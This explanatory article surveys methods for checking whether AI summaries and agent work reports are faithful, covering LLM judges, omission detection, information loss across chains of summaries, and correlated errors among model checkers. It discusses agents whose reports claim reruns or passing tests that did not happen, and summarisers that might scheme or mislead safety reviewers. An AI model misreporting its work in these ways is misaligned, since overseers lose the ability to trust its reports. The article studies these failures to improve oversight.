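Here are two lines from the log of the invented experiment with the leaked test questions:

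```
mean accuracy over 5 runs: old data 71%, new data 75%
leak check: 300 of 2000 test questions found in new training data
```

And here is a summary to score:

> Mean accuracy over 5 runs rose from 71% to 75% with the new data. A rerun without the leaked questions gave 75% again.

As before, no rerun took place, so the second sentence is false.

The oldest scores count shared words. ROUGE, from 2004, compares a summary with one that a person wrote, but the same kind of count can be used to compare a summary with its source. Eleven of this summary's 23 words appear in the two log lines, so its score is 11/23, or 0.48. Replacing the second sentence with a true one, "There was no rerun without the leaked questions", would lower the score to 10/22, or 0.45. The false version scores higher because it repeats "75%".

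An entailment model takes two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The program SummaC applies such a model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary, and combines the results. In the example, the log implies the first sentence but not the second. A program that averages the sentences' scores would give the summary 0.5, and one that fails a summary for any unsupported sentence would give it 0.

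Because a sentence can be partly true, other methods split the text further. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on biographies, breaks a text into claims that each state one fact. The score is the share of these claims that a trusted source supports.

| Atomic claim | Does the log support it? |
|---|---|
| Accuracy was 71% with the old data | Yes |
| Accuracy was 75% with the new data | Yes |
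| The figures are averages over five runs | Yes |
| There was a rerun without the leaked questions | No |
| The rerun gave 75% | No |

The summary scores 3/5, or 0.6. The score depends on how the software splits the text into claims. The summary's second sentence also implies that some questions leaked, which is true, and counting that as a claim would raise the score to 4/6.

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) ran FActScore and three later methods of the same kind on summaries written by people and models. On average, the human summaries scored 0.04 to 0.13 higher, and no model came first on all four measures.

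The fourth kind of score comes from an LLM judge, a language model asked to check or grade a text. The judge needs the source as well as the summary. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested three judges with and without the source. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty texts a judge flags and the share of sound texts it accepts, so guessing scores 50%. The judges scored 57% to 59% without the source and 78% to 80% with it. The cheapest judge with the source beat the most expensive one without it, even though the most expensive cost at least ten times as much.

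In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant replied that the passages it had found did not contain the answer, although one of them gave a price range. A judge that saw only the reply missed the error in all three attempts, but caught it when it also had the passages. Similarly, a judge that sees an agent's work report without the trace cannot tell whether a rerun mentioned in the report happened.

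The judge may not need the whole trace, however. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge kept 98% of its ability to find errors when it saw only the 11% of the source most relevant to the claims. They also found that a small entailment model matched an LLM judge at finding errors in text that stayed close to its source. On summaries, which paraphrase, the small model scored 52%, barely better than guessing.

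### How well the scores agree with people

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared many checkers on four sets of human-labelled summaries. Several of the researchers worked at Vectara, which publishes rankings of models by how often their summaries contain unsupported statements.

| Kind of checker | Best model of its kind | Average balanced accuracy |
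|---|---|---|
| Small model trained to spot unsupported text, whole summary | Bespoke-MiniCheck | 73.5% |
| LLM judge, claim by claim | GPT-4o | 73.0% |
| LLM judge, whole summary | GPT-4o | 77.4% |

Splitting the summary into claims didn't help GPT-4o. The hardest of the four sets consists of articles whose summaries earlier checkers often disagreed about, and no checker scored above 69% on it. Tamber and colleagues then gave each judge nine other summaries of the same article, with human notes on their errors. The best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, reached 84%. This method is useful for ranking models on a fixed set of articles, but a new agent trace has no annotated summaries to give the judge.

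Newer judges do better. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges on single sentences, and GPT-5 reached a balanced accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 60.8% for a small trained model. GPT-5 still missed 29% of the unfaithful sentences, and 30% of its flags were wrong. The labels may slightly favour GPT-5, because its disagreements with them, and those of four other models, prompted the annotators to look again. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark on long documents, reports that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each agreed with people on about 91% of single facts.

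Automatic checkers are less accurate when the source is longer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on human-labelled AI answers to questions about supplied documents. The F1 of a judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 0.71 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 for sources over 5,000. The scores of all the other checkers fell more. Five thousand characters is about 800 words, and the trace of an ordinary coding session is many times longer. Current models handle long texts better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, so the drop is probably smaller now.

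### Why the people disagree

Human labels are less reliable than these percentages suggest, partly because annotators don't always answer the same question. Some researchers use "hallucination" for a statement the source doesn't support, and others for a false statement. According to *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), software that checks against a reference text tends to mark correct extra details as hallucinations. Removing such details from the answers reduced the share of correct answers it wrongly flagged from 52.9% to 23.2%. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* adds that checking against the source alone penalizes human writers more, since they often add background on purpose.

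Annotators who agree to judge only against the source can still differ over how much outside knowledge to allow. In an example from Ding and colleagues, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus wore a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he won the Masters Tournament. The winner of the Masters receives a green jacket, so a golf fan would accept the summary, but a reader who doesn't know this would find no support for it. About 9% of the sentences in their collection needed outside knowledge of this kind. A few others were ambiguous. One summary described a factory's move "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007", which could mean that either the protests or the move happened in 2007. The source gives that date only for the protests.

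Annotators also make mistakes. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators over two rounds, but a single annotator was still right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. The researchers suspect the length of the sources caused the errors.

People may also forgive a false sentence when the rest of the summary is accurate. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested whether human labels follow the strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful. They had five language models judge every sentence in four collections of summaries, then checked whether the human label on each summary was closer to the average of the sentence verdicts or to the result of the strict rule. The average fitted better with all five models on two collections and with three of the five on the other two.

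An annotator then reviewed 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries labelled faithful, and found 61 of them unsupported. HaluEval, one of the two clearest collections, is weaker evidence than it looks because Ding and colleagues list ChatGPT as its annotator, but the other showed the same pattern. If summaries with a single error are labelled faithful, a checker can rank first for agreement with people by passing them too. Such a checker would be a poor choice for work reports, where accurate sentences don't make up for a false "all tests pass".

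### A judge that failed its check

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could not rely on their model's count of unsupported claims, because the model did badly when they checked 99 of its judgments by hand. They had used fixed rules to check claims that named a file or command, and a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to judge most of the others. In the hand check, they decided whether any action in the log supported each claim without seeing the model's judgment.

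| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 | 63 |
| Total | 66 | 33 | 99 |

The two agreed on 29 + 26 = 55 claims, or 56%. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. A model that approved two thirds of the claims at random would match the hand labels on this share of them:

(36/99 × 66/99) + (63/99 × 33/99) = 0.242 + 0.212 = 0.455

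Cohen's kappa measures how far the real agreement gets from luck towards perfection. It is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for full agreement:

kappa = (0.556 − 0.455) ÷ (1 − 0.455) = 0.19

Careful human annotators usually reach much higher values. Linguists who marked whether summary sentences were ambiguous reached about 0.73 in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025). On a related measure, three programmers who checked AI summaries of code for *ReFEree* (2026) reached 0.74 for whole summaries and 0.84 for segments, though they started from suggested labels. The judges in *DocScope* reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.79 against the combined human labels.

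The model's errors also mostly favoured the agents, by 37 to seven. It judged 35.3% of the claims in the whole collection to be unsupported. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich conclude from this figure only that the true share is probably higher, because the model was so lenient.

It would also be a mistake to replace 35.3% with the 64% of claims that failed the check by hand (63 of 99), because the researchers chose those 99 to cover each kind of verdict, and only from claims that the fixed rules could not settle. They kept their finding that reports omit about nine actions in ten, though it also uses some of the model's matches. Matches that give agents too much credit can only make the reports look more complete than they are.

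They report only one set of hand labels, so some of the 44 disagreements may be human errors. The same model had passed a check on another task, extracting the steps of an agent's plan from its text, with an F1 of 0.81. The researchers had set the pass mark at 0.75 in advance. A good result on one task is evidently weak evidence of accuracy on another.

### FaithDetector

Yang and colleagues had much more success with their checker, FaithDetector. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, and receives a work report with the trace that led up to it. It lists the claims that can be checked, compares each one with the trace, and returns a verdict with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the four categories of false claim the researchers had found earlier. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and only asked whether it could find any unfaithful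 claims.

They tested both on 2,356 claims from 409 reports. The percentages they published correspond to these counts:

| | FaithDetector | Plain question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 | 289 |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. In one report, an agent described a list as having "infinite scroll" when it had a "Load more" button, an error that FaithDetector caught but the plain question did not.

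The counts give kappas of about 0.86 for FaithDetector and 0.61 for the plain question, so even the plain question did much better than the judge that failed. The stronger model is probably one reason. Another is that simple rules could not settle any of the 99 claims in the failed test, while this test included many easy claims.

How well the 93% generalizes beyond this test depends on the labels. The team that labelled the claims also devised the categories and built the detector around them. FaithDetector therefore had guidance on what the team counted as unfaithful, while the plain question had none, and part of the 13-point gap may come from that guidance. The test also covers only the claims that the team extracted and could settle, so it does not show how many other false claims the detector would miss. Yang and colleagues warn that their labels, and the step that matched the detector's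 alarms to the labelled claims, may share errors with the detector.

Chen and colleagues show how large such an effect can be when a model supplies the labels. Two of their language-model checkers had F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.91 against labels from a language model, but only 0.69 and 0.67 against human labels. People labelled the claims for FaithDetector, so any inflation of its scores should be much smaller. Testing it on sessions labelled by another team would give a better estimate of the inflation.

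### Looking for what is missing

FaithDetector can check only the claims a report makes. If the summary of the leak experiment stopped after its first sentence, all three of its claims would be true and its FActScore would rise from 0.6 to 1, but the reader would no longer learn that any questions had leaked. To find omissions, a checker has to go through the whole source, decide which facts matter, and see whether the summary contains them.

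Deciding what matters seems to be the harder step. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) studied meeting summaries and found that an LLM judge agreed with people on completeness about as often as the people agreed with each other, though it did worse on faithfulness. But the people and the judge all worked from lists of facts the judge had drawn up, so the test could not detect facts missing from those lists.

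Two papers from November 2026 take on different halves of the problem. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, worked on AI summaries of hospital stays, where omissions are common. They cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five unsupported statements. Their method learns what matters from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models came into wide use:

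1. GPT-5-mini went through the notes from 5,000 hospital stays, 2.9 million sentences in all, and marked whether the clinician's summary had included the content of each one.
2. The researchers used most of these marks to train a small model that predicts which sentences a clinician would include.
3. For a new patient, the small model ranks the sentences in the notes, and an LLM judge checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100.
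4. The method presents the sentences that the summary doesn't cover as possible omissions.

Two doctors reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing which method had produced them. The alternative was to have GPT-5-mini decide what was important.

| Out of 250 candidates | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doctor confirmed the omission | 141 | 83 |
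| Both doctors confirmed it | 71 | 17 |

OmitEHR also cost less, at 3 to 13 cents per summary, because the small model reads the full notes and the expensive judge sees only 100 sentences. But the doctors agreed on only half of the omissions that either of them confirmed, so even experts don't share a clear standard for what a summary must contain. The doctors also saw a short AI-written explanation beside each candidate, which may have swayed them. The training marks are rough too, since GPT-5-mini's marks had kappas of 0.41 and 0.45 with two clinicians, compared with 0.65 between the clinicians.

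The biggest gap is that Lin and colleagues did not measure how many omissions the method misses, because that would have required doctors to read about 580 sentences per patient. All the data came from one hospital, and the model may have learned to leave out whatever that hospital's clinicians habitually left out. Adapting the method to agents would require a large collection of good human-written reports on agents' traces, which probably doesn't exist.

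Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, start with a fact that someone has already picked out and test whether the summary depends on it. A language model can calculate how probable any given text is, word by word. The method calculates this for the summary twice, once after the original source and once after a copy with the chosen fact changed, then takes the difference:

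drop = average log-probability with the original source − average log-probability with the changed source

In one example, someone in a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well, and the changed copy has "two thirds" instead. The change makes a summary that repeats "three quarters" less probable, but hardly affects the probability of one that mentions only "a large share" of schools. If the change cut the probability of one word in a 20-word summary from 50% to 5% and left the other words alone, the average log probability per word would drop by ln(0.5/0.05) ÷ 20, or about 0.12. A drop near zero suggests that the summary omits the fact.

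The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries that were nearly identical except that one lacked the fact. Averaging over up to three changed versions of each source, the method ranked an incomplete summary as more suspect than a complete one 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities, compared with 50% for guessing. The best alternative that only compared texts reached 64%, but the alternatives all used small or older models.

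Part of this success comes from wording. In one case, replacing "simple" with "complex" in the source gave the right answer, but replacing it with "straightforward", which barely changes the meaning, had almost no effect on the complete summary relative to the incomplete one and slightly reversed their order. When Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted the effect of such harmless rewording, the success rate with one changed version fell from 71–78% to 59–62%. Twelve of the 80 pairs had construction faults, but leaving them out made little difference.

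The sources in the test were at most 3,500 characters long, a small fraction of a typical trace. The user must also choose which facts to check, so they would have to know about the leak on line 143 of the log before checking whether the report mentioned it.

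## Passing on findings through one summary and through many

Besides comparing a summary with its source, researchers can give the summary to a reader and measure what the reader can then do. A team tried this in July 2026 as a small-scale version of a larger problem. Suppose AI agents have produced 10,000 pages of safety research, and someone has to decide whether the next model is safe to release. Nobody can read all of it, so an agent condenses it into a few pages. The team wanted to know how much a weaker reader can learn from such a summary.

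### One summary for a weaker reader

The researchers invented 48 languages with grammar rules taken from an atlas of real languages. For each one, a strong model received a vocabulary list and 100 short translations, worked out the grammar and wrote a summary within a strict length limit. A weaker model, Gemma 3 12B, then used the vocabulary list and the summary to translate 40 new phrases into English. In one of the languages, *donumigine fibativeb mikikerap* means "frog holds bird". The object comes first, then the subject, then the verb, and animal objects take the prefix *donu-*.

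| What Gemma received besides the vocabulary list | Phrases translated correctly |
|---|---|
| All 100 examples | 40% |
| The best summary, by Claude Opus 4.8, at most 150 tokens | 43% |
| The same summary and all 100 examples | 50% |

The first two results are equal within the margin of error, so Opus's summary of about 110 words helped Gemma about as much as all 100 examples did. Giving Gemma both helped more, and beat the examples alone in 39 of the 48 languages. But Opus got 99% of the phrases right with the examples, while Gemma got more than half wrong even with the summary.

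Gemma also did better with the summary than with the complete rulebook from which the researchers had generated the language. To test whether Opus had helped by leaving out rules that would confuse Gemma, they cut the rulebook down to the rules Opus had mentioned. Gemma still did better with the summary, so the wording made the difference. For example, the rulebook gives the frog language's word order as "OSV", whereas Opus spelled out which noun was the object and which the subject.

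Longer summaries made Gemma's translations worse, by about seven percentage points for Opus's summaries. When Gemma only had to judge whether a translation was correct, extra length did no harm, and accuracy levelled off at up to 77%. An even weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, translated no better with a summary than without one, but its accuracy at judging translations rose from 51%, about chance, to 64%. This is encouraging for oversight, since a person overseeing research usually has to judge results rather than produce them.

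Skill at the task did not guarantee good summaries. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 93% of the phrases correctly itself, not far behind Opus, but its best summary helped Gemma only about as much as 15 examples would. In the frog language, it put the verb in the wrong place. A company that picks research agents by their results could end up with agents that do good work but explain it badly.

The researchers also gave the summarisers conflicting evidence by rewriting some of the examples with the wrong word order. Sonnet still stated a word order even when half the examples were wrong. Opus often declined to commit itself, which was better, but in the frog language it wrote that the subject, object and verb could come in any order, although the true order was fixed. This presented the conflicting evidence as a rule of the language, so a reader wouldn't learn that many of the examples contradicted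 one another.

All of this assumes that the summariser is not scheming, meaning that it isn't secretly working against the people it reports to. The researchers state this condition and warn that even an honest summariser may omit rare but important findings. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that agents with no intention of sabotage could still produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments, because much of the research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The language experiment tested summaries under easier conditions than real safety research would offer, because every phrase had a correct translation.

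### Information that a summary cannot restore

A summary can help a reader more than the material it came from. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains this by distinguishing the information in a text from the information that a reader of limited ability can use. An encrypted message contains as much information as the original, because someone with unlimited computing power could decipher it. Decrypting it adds no information in that sense, but it lets an ordinary reader understand the message. Gemma was similarly limited. When it wrote its own summary of the examples, the summary was no more useful to it than the vocabulary list alone.

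In the strict sense, though, the amount of information can only stay the same or fall. This result is called the data-processing inequality. If one agent summarises a log and another agent summarises that summary without seeing the log, then:

information about the log in the later summary ≤ information about the log in the earlier summary

The invented experiment with the leaked test questions shows why. A clean version of it would have the same log, except that the automatic check found no leaks. If the agent's summary does not mention leaks, it will be the same for both experiments, and a second agent that reads only this summary cannot tell them apart, however capable it is. The second agent could add a general warning that test questions sometimes leak, but it would add the same warning to both experiments, so the reader would learn nothing about either one.

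A later agent can correct a salience error. If the earlier summary mentions the leak in its last line, the agent can move it to the top of the next summary, where a busy reader will see it. If the earlier summary omits the leak, later summaries will omit it too unless someone goes back to the log.

### The arithmetic of repeated summaries

Suppose that each summariser in a chain keeps a certain caveat with probability 0.9, and that a lost caveat never comes back. The chance that it survives five summaries is:

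0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

If a report has ten such caveats, the chance that all of them survive is 0.59¹⁰, or about 1 in 200.

When agents summarise in a tree, as the analysis agents in the Hugging Face investigation did with their subagents, the number of steps depends on how much each agent can read. If each agent can read 100 reports, condensing 10,000 reports into one takes two levels, and the caveat survives with probability 0.81. If each can read only ten, it takes four levels and the probability falls to 0.66. Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, point out that without a limit on reading, one agent with access to everything would do at least as well as any hierarchy.

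The figure of 59% is too low if some caveats are more likely to survive a summary than others. Suppose that every summariser drops the same one caveat in ten. The average chance of surviving one step is still 0.9, but 90% of the caveats survive five steps, because all the losses happen at the first. With the same average chance, other differences between caveats leave between 59% and 90% of them after five steps.

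Belem and colleagues found this kind of pattern in scientific text. They had five models paraphrase a finding, then paraphrase their own paraphrase, up to five times. How certain the finding sounded changed mostly in the first round and little afterwards.

The results were different for sentences from radiology reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of them more certain after one round of paraphrasing and 40% after five. The errors accumulated, but more slowly than if each round had affected a fresh 20% of the remaining sentences, which would have brought the total to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). The medical sentences contained about three times as many words expressing uncertainty as the scientific ones, so the models had more of them to remove. In one case, a radiologist listed lung disease as one possible explanation for an image, and Qwen3 8B's paraphrase presented it as the explanation.

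The figure can also be too high, because a fact that has survived many steps can still be lost. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) follows one fact, a person's favourite skincare brand, through a summary that GPT-6 Luna rewrote after every session. In session 8 the summary was 340 words long and the fact was 40% of the way through. By session 30 the summary had grown to 1,255 words and the fact was 93% of the way through. The next five rewrites all exceeded the length limit, so the software cut between 159 and 630 words from the end of each, and the fact disappeared. If it had had a 90% chance of surviving each rewrite, its chance of lasting the some thirty sessions it did would have been only 4%. Its survival depended far more on its position in the text than on any fixed probability.

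*MaxIM* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, a series of rewrites loses at most as much useful information as the number of rewrites times the largest loss in any one of them. If no rewrite loses more than 0.1 bits, five rewrites lose at most 0.5. This limit is reassuring only if every rewrite loses little, which is not the case for a cut of 630 words.

### Small models and the game of telephone

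Research on chains like these began by comparing them to the children's game of telephone, in which players whisper a message from one to the next. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) examined whether texts that a model repeatedly rewrites drift towards a few stable forms, called attractors. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), Mohamed, Geng and colleagues measured the loss of facts when small models translated English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times.

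In one news story, a lorry driver was fined after his load of stone slabs fell off on a bend and wrecked a passing car. Llama 3.1 8B repeatedly translated the story through Thai. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined, and by the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. Translation through French did much less damage. When each round ran through French, Thai, Chinese and German, with one of two models picked at random for each translation, only about 5% of the facts were still correct after ten rounds.

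Mohamed and colleagues slowed the losses with stricter instructions or a lower temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Near zero temperature, Llama's translations through French lost a few facts in the first two rounds and then stayed stable. But in Belem and colleagues' experiments, removing the randomness made changes in certainty more common, and most of the additional changes made the text sound more certain, so a stable text may still overstate what is known.

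These models had seven to nine billion parameters and are far behind current ones. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, tested whether a stronger model would do better at a task closer to agents' handoffs. Each chain of six handoffs began with a brief containing twelve facts, such as who was responsible, the deadline and what was prohibited. At each handoff, an agent rewrote the whole brief for the next agent, which saw only that version. A language model then answered twelve questions using only the final message, and a program compared the answers with the original facts.

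Zeng tested five message formats, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the strong model and Qwen2.5-1.5B as the weak one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also answered the questions in every test. One format was JSON, a standard way of writing data in labelled fields. The JSON messages always had the same six fields, including people, quantities and prohibitions.

| Message format | Strong model: facts correct after six handoffs | Weak model: points lost between the first and sixth handoffs |
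|---|---|---|
| Prose, with no special instructions | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| Prose, with instructions to keep every fact | 100% | 14.5 |
| JSON with fixed fields | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Three-part statements (subject, relation, object) | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| List of labels and values | 97.7% | 14.2 |

The strong model lost few facts as it passed the brief along, and most of that loss came when it first converted the brief into the new format. If each step kept 90% of the facts, only 53% would remain after six steps. That estimate greatly overstates the loss for a capable model that has to copy everything.

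The weak model kept facts best in JSON once they were included, but it left many out of its first JSON message. After one handoff, its JSON messages had 80% of the facts, compared with 96% for prose with instructions to keep every fact. After six, the prose still had 82% and the JSON about 75%. At those rates, JSON would overtake the prose after nine or ten handoffs, but Zeng did not test chains that long.

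A format that preserves facts also preserves errors. In some chains with the weak model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third handoff. After the sixth, the wrong name remained in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the format, about as often as the right name survived in unaltered chains. The change did no detectable damage to the other eleven facts. No agent could have corrected the name, because nothing else in the message indicated the right one.

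Zeng's agents were told to pass on everything, and they had no length limit, so they didn't have to choose what to keep. The experiment tested copying, so it doesn't show what happens when agents have to shorten the text at each step or don't yet know what matters.

### Handing over unfinished work

Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested both conditions with 56 small text-based games whose rules the agents had to discover. In one game, the player sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, one button starts a timed operation, and the game ends if the player doesn't complete the operation within three moves. The screen shows none of these rules. Each attempt has a new starting layout, so only the rules are worth passing on.

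The experiment compared one agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The rules could fit in a note that short. The designer had written them within the limit, and agents given the designer's note scored at least 4.61 out of 5 on average. All six models still learned less in the chain. The eighth agent did only about as well as a single agent on its fourth attempt, or on an even earlier attempt for two of the weaker models. Depending on the model, the chain lost 19% to 48% of what a single agent gained from experience.

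Liu then varied what the agents could read in order to find where the loss occurred. These are the scores for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten games where its loss was largest, averaged over the last four attempts:

| What the player received | What the writer of the note had read | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and its own game | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The records of all games so far | 3.47 |
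| The records of all earlier games | No note | 4.29 |
| Its own memory of all earlier games | No note | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full records did as well as the agent that had played all the games. Summarizing the full records in a note lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous note instead of from the records lowered it by another 1.82 points, which is 70% of the total loss. For GPT-6 Astra, that share was 82%.

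These shares are probably somewhat inflated. Liu picked the games with the largest measured loss, so some of their chains had probably been unlucky, which would make any other method look better by comparison. Over all 56 games, writing from the records recovered 0.39 of Sol's 0.64 points of loss, or 61%. In the ten worst games for a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, writing from the records recovered only 40%, and a single compression accounted for slightly more of the loss than the repeated ones. Repeated compression caused most of the loss for the two strongest models, but Liu did not show this for all six.

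The results for the notes are close to the arithmetic above. If one of Sol's notes stated a rule correctly, the next note did too in 89% of cases. Each agent also played its own game, so a rule missing from one note appeared in the next 14% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses would balance when the notes contained about 56% of the rules (0.14 ÷ (0.14 + 0.11)). The real notes levelled off at about 50%.

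Liu's explanation is that notes contain conclusions, and some rules take several games to work out. A player may see a lamp glow dimly and learn nothing from it. The pattern becomes visible only when players compare what they saw, but each of them left the detail out because it seemed to mean nothing. The same could happen in the invented experiment, where the memory failure in run 4 did not matter. If the next two agents each had one such failure and didn't report it, the three failures might point to a real fault, but nobody would know of more than one.

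The games are small and artificial, and Liu doesn't claim that losses in software work would be the same size. People may also be better at passing on findings. Liu cites an earlier experiment in which chains of people left messages for one another about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who had unlimited attempts. But those players did not face a new layout each time, and many of Liu's games have rules that take more than one attempt to discover.

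### Ways to limit the loss

Better instructions to the writer did little. In the ten games above, Sol scored 1.65 with a plain request for a note, 1.98 when Liu asked the writer to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when Liu asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Allowing notes of up to 1,500 characters helped much more, raising the score to 3.83, probably because there was room for observations that nobody could explain yet. Allowing 3,000 characters brought no further gain. Zeng's fixed fields help in a different way, by keeping a weak model from losing facts already in the message, but they cannot supply an observation that the writer left out as too trivial.

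Another approach is to add to the notes without rewriting them. In *ConCise* (2026), Yan, Tang and colleagues have a model answer a question in several rounds of searching. After each round, the model writes a short conclusion, and the software adds it to a list that later rounds cannot change. Each conclusion is therefore preserved, but anything the model leaves out of it is lost. Compared with carrying every document forward, this cut the text the model had to read in the fourth round by 65%. Average accuracy rose by 8.4 percentage points with one search method and fell by 1.1 points with another.

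Yan and colleagues did not test a version that rewrites its summary in each round, so their claim that a fixed list is better than repeated rewriting rests on the data-processing inequality.

The list can also make mistakes permanent. One question asked which of two films had the director who died first. After the first round, the model wrote that it could not determine the answer. It repeated this in the next two rounds despite new evidence, and its final answer was wrong. When given the full documents, the model answered correctly. Yan and colleagues suggest holding back uncertain conclusions for a while, or keeping the original documents from the last two rounds so that the model can change its mind, but they have not tested either idea.

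Going back to the source has the best experimental support, both from Liu's results and from *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025). Ou and Lapata found that merging summaries of summaries can amplify made-up details. Llama 3.1 models did better on legal and narrative texts when each merge also included relevant passages from the original, or citations to it. Liu recommends storing the full record outside the agent's working memory and giving it to whoever writes the next summary.

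Writers who always start from the full record have to read much more. In a chain of eight sessions, they read a total of 36 sessions' worth of text (1 + 2 + … + 8), compared with eight if each reads only the latest session and the previous note. With 100 sessions, the totals are 5,050 and 100. At some point the record becomes too long for any model to read in one go, and agents have to divide it up and summarise the parts, which brings back the problem. Terra's smaller gain suggests that the writer must also be capable.

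It takes less work to list the claims in the source once and check which of them each new summary has dropped. *ReadingMachine* (2026) describes a system that does this for large collections of documents and puts the missing claims, called orphans, back into the text. Its developers argue that language models do not keep track of what they have left out, so generating another summary cannot reveal the gaps. The number of orphans stayed high and rose from one pass to the next, partly because the system wrote each summary from scratch and could drop the claims it had just restored.

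## When the same model writes the work and checks it

People who can't read a whole trace often ask a model to check the report. The easiest choice is the model that did the work, in the same conversation or a new one, but some coding tools let users choose another company's model. Any second reader helps only if it catches errors the first one missed.

A model can be a poor checker of its own work for two reasons. It may have a blind spot and miss an error for the same reason it made the error. It may also rate a text more highly because it wrote it, which is called self-preference. Using another company's model as the checker removes self-preference, but that model may have the same blind spots.

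### The arithmetic of a second checker

Suppose that 100 work reports each contain a false claim, and two checkers each miss 20 of them. If their misses are unrelated, the second checker will miss 20% of the 20 reports that the first missed, so four will get past both. If they always miss the same reports, all 20 will.

Correlation measures where a pair of checkers falls between these extremes. It is 0 if their misses are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each checker misses a share p of the errors and the correlation is ρ, then:

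share that both miss = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this comes to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12. Twelve in every 100 false reports get through, three times as many as with independent checkers. The second checker misses 20% of errors overall but 60% of those the first checker missed.

Adding more checkers helps less and less. Statisticians convert k correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

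effective number = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

When checkers' votes have a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and no number of checkers provides more than two would. These figures don't predict how often a majority will be right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. On another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate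 models, even if they came from different companies.

These percentages can't go into the formula above, because they measure how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, not how often both were wrong about the same question. But they do help explain how a checker fails, since a model tends to approve a wrong answer it would have given itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grades overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company as the grader.

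Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, as a checker does when it compares a summary with its source. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Human annotators disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

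Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three newer models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. At that correlation, two judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong about 4.8% of the time, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent.

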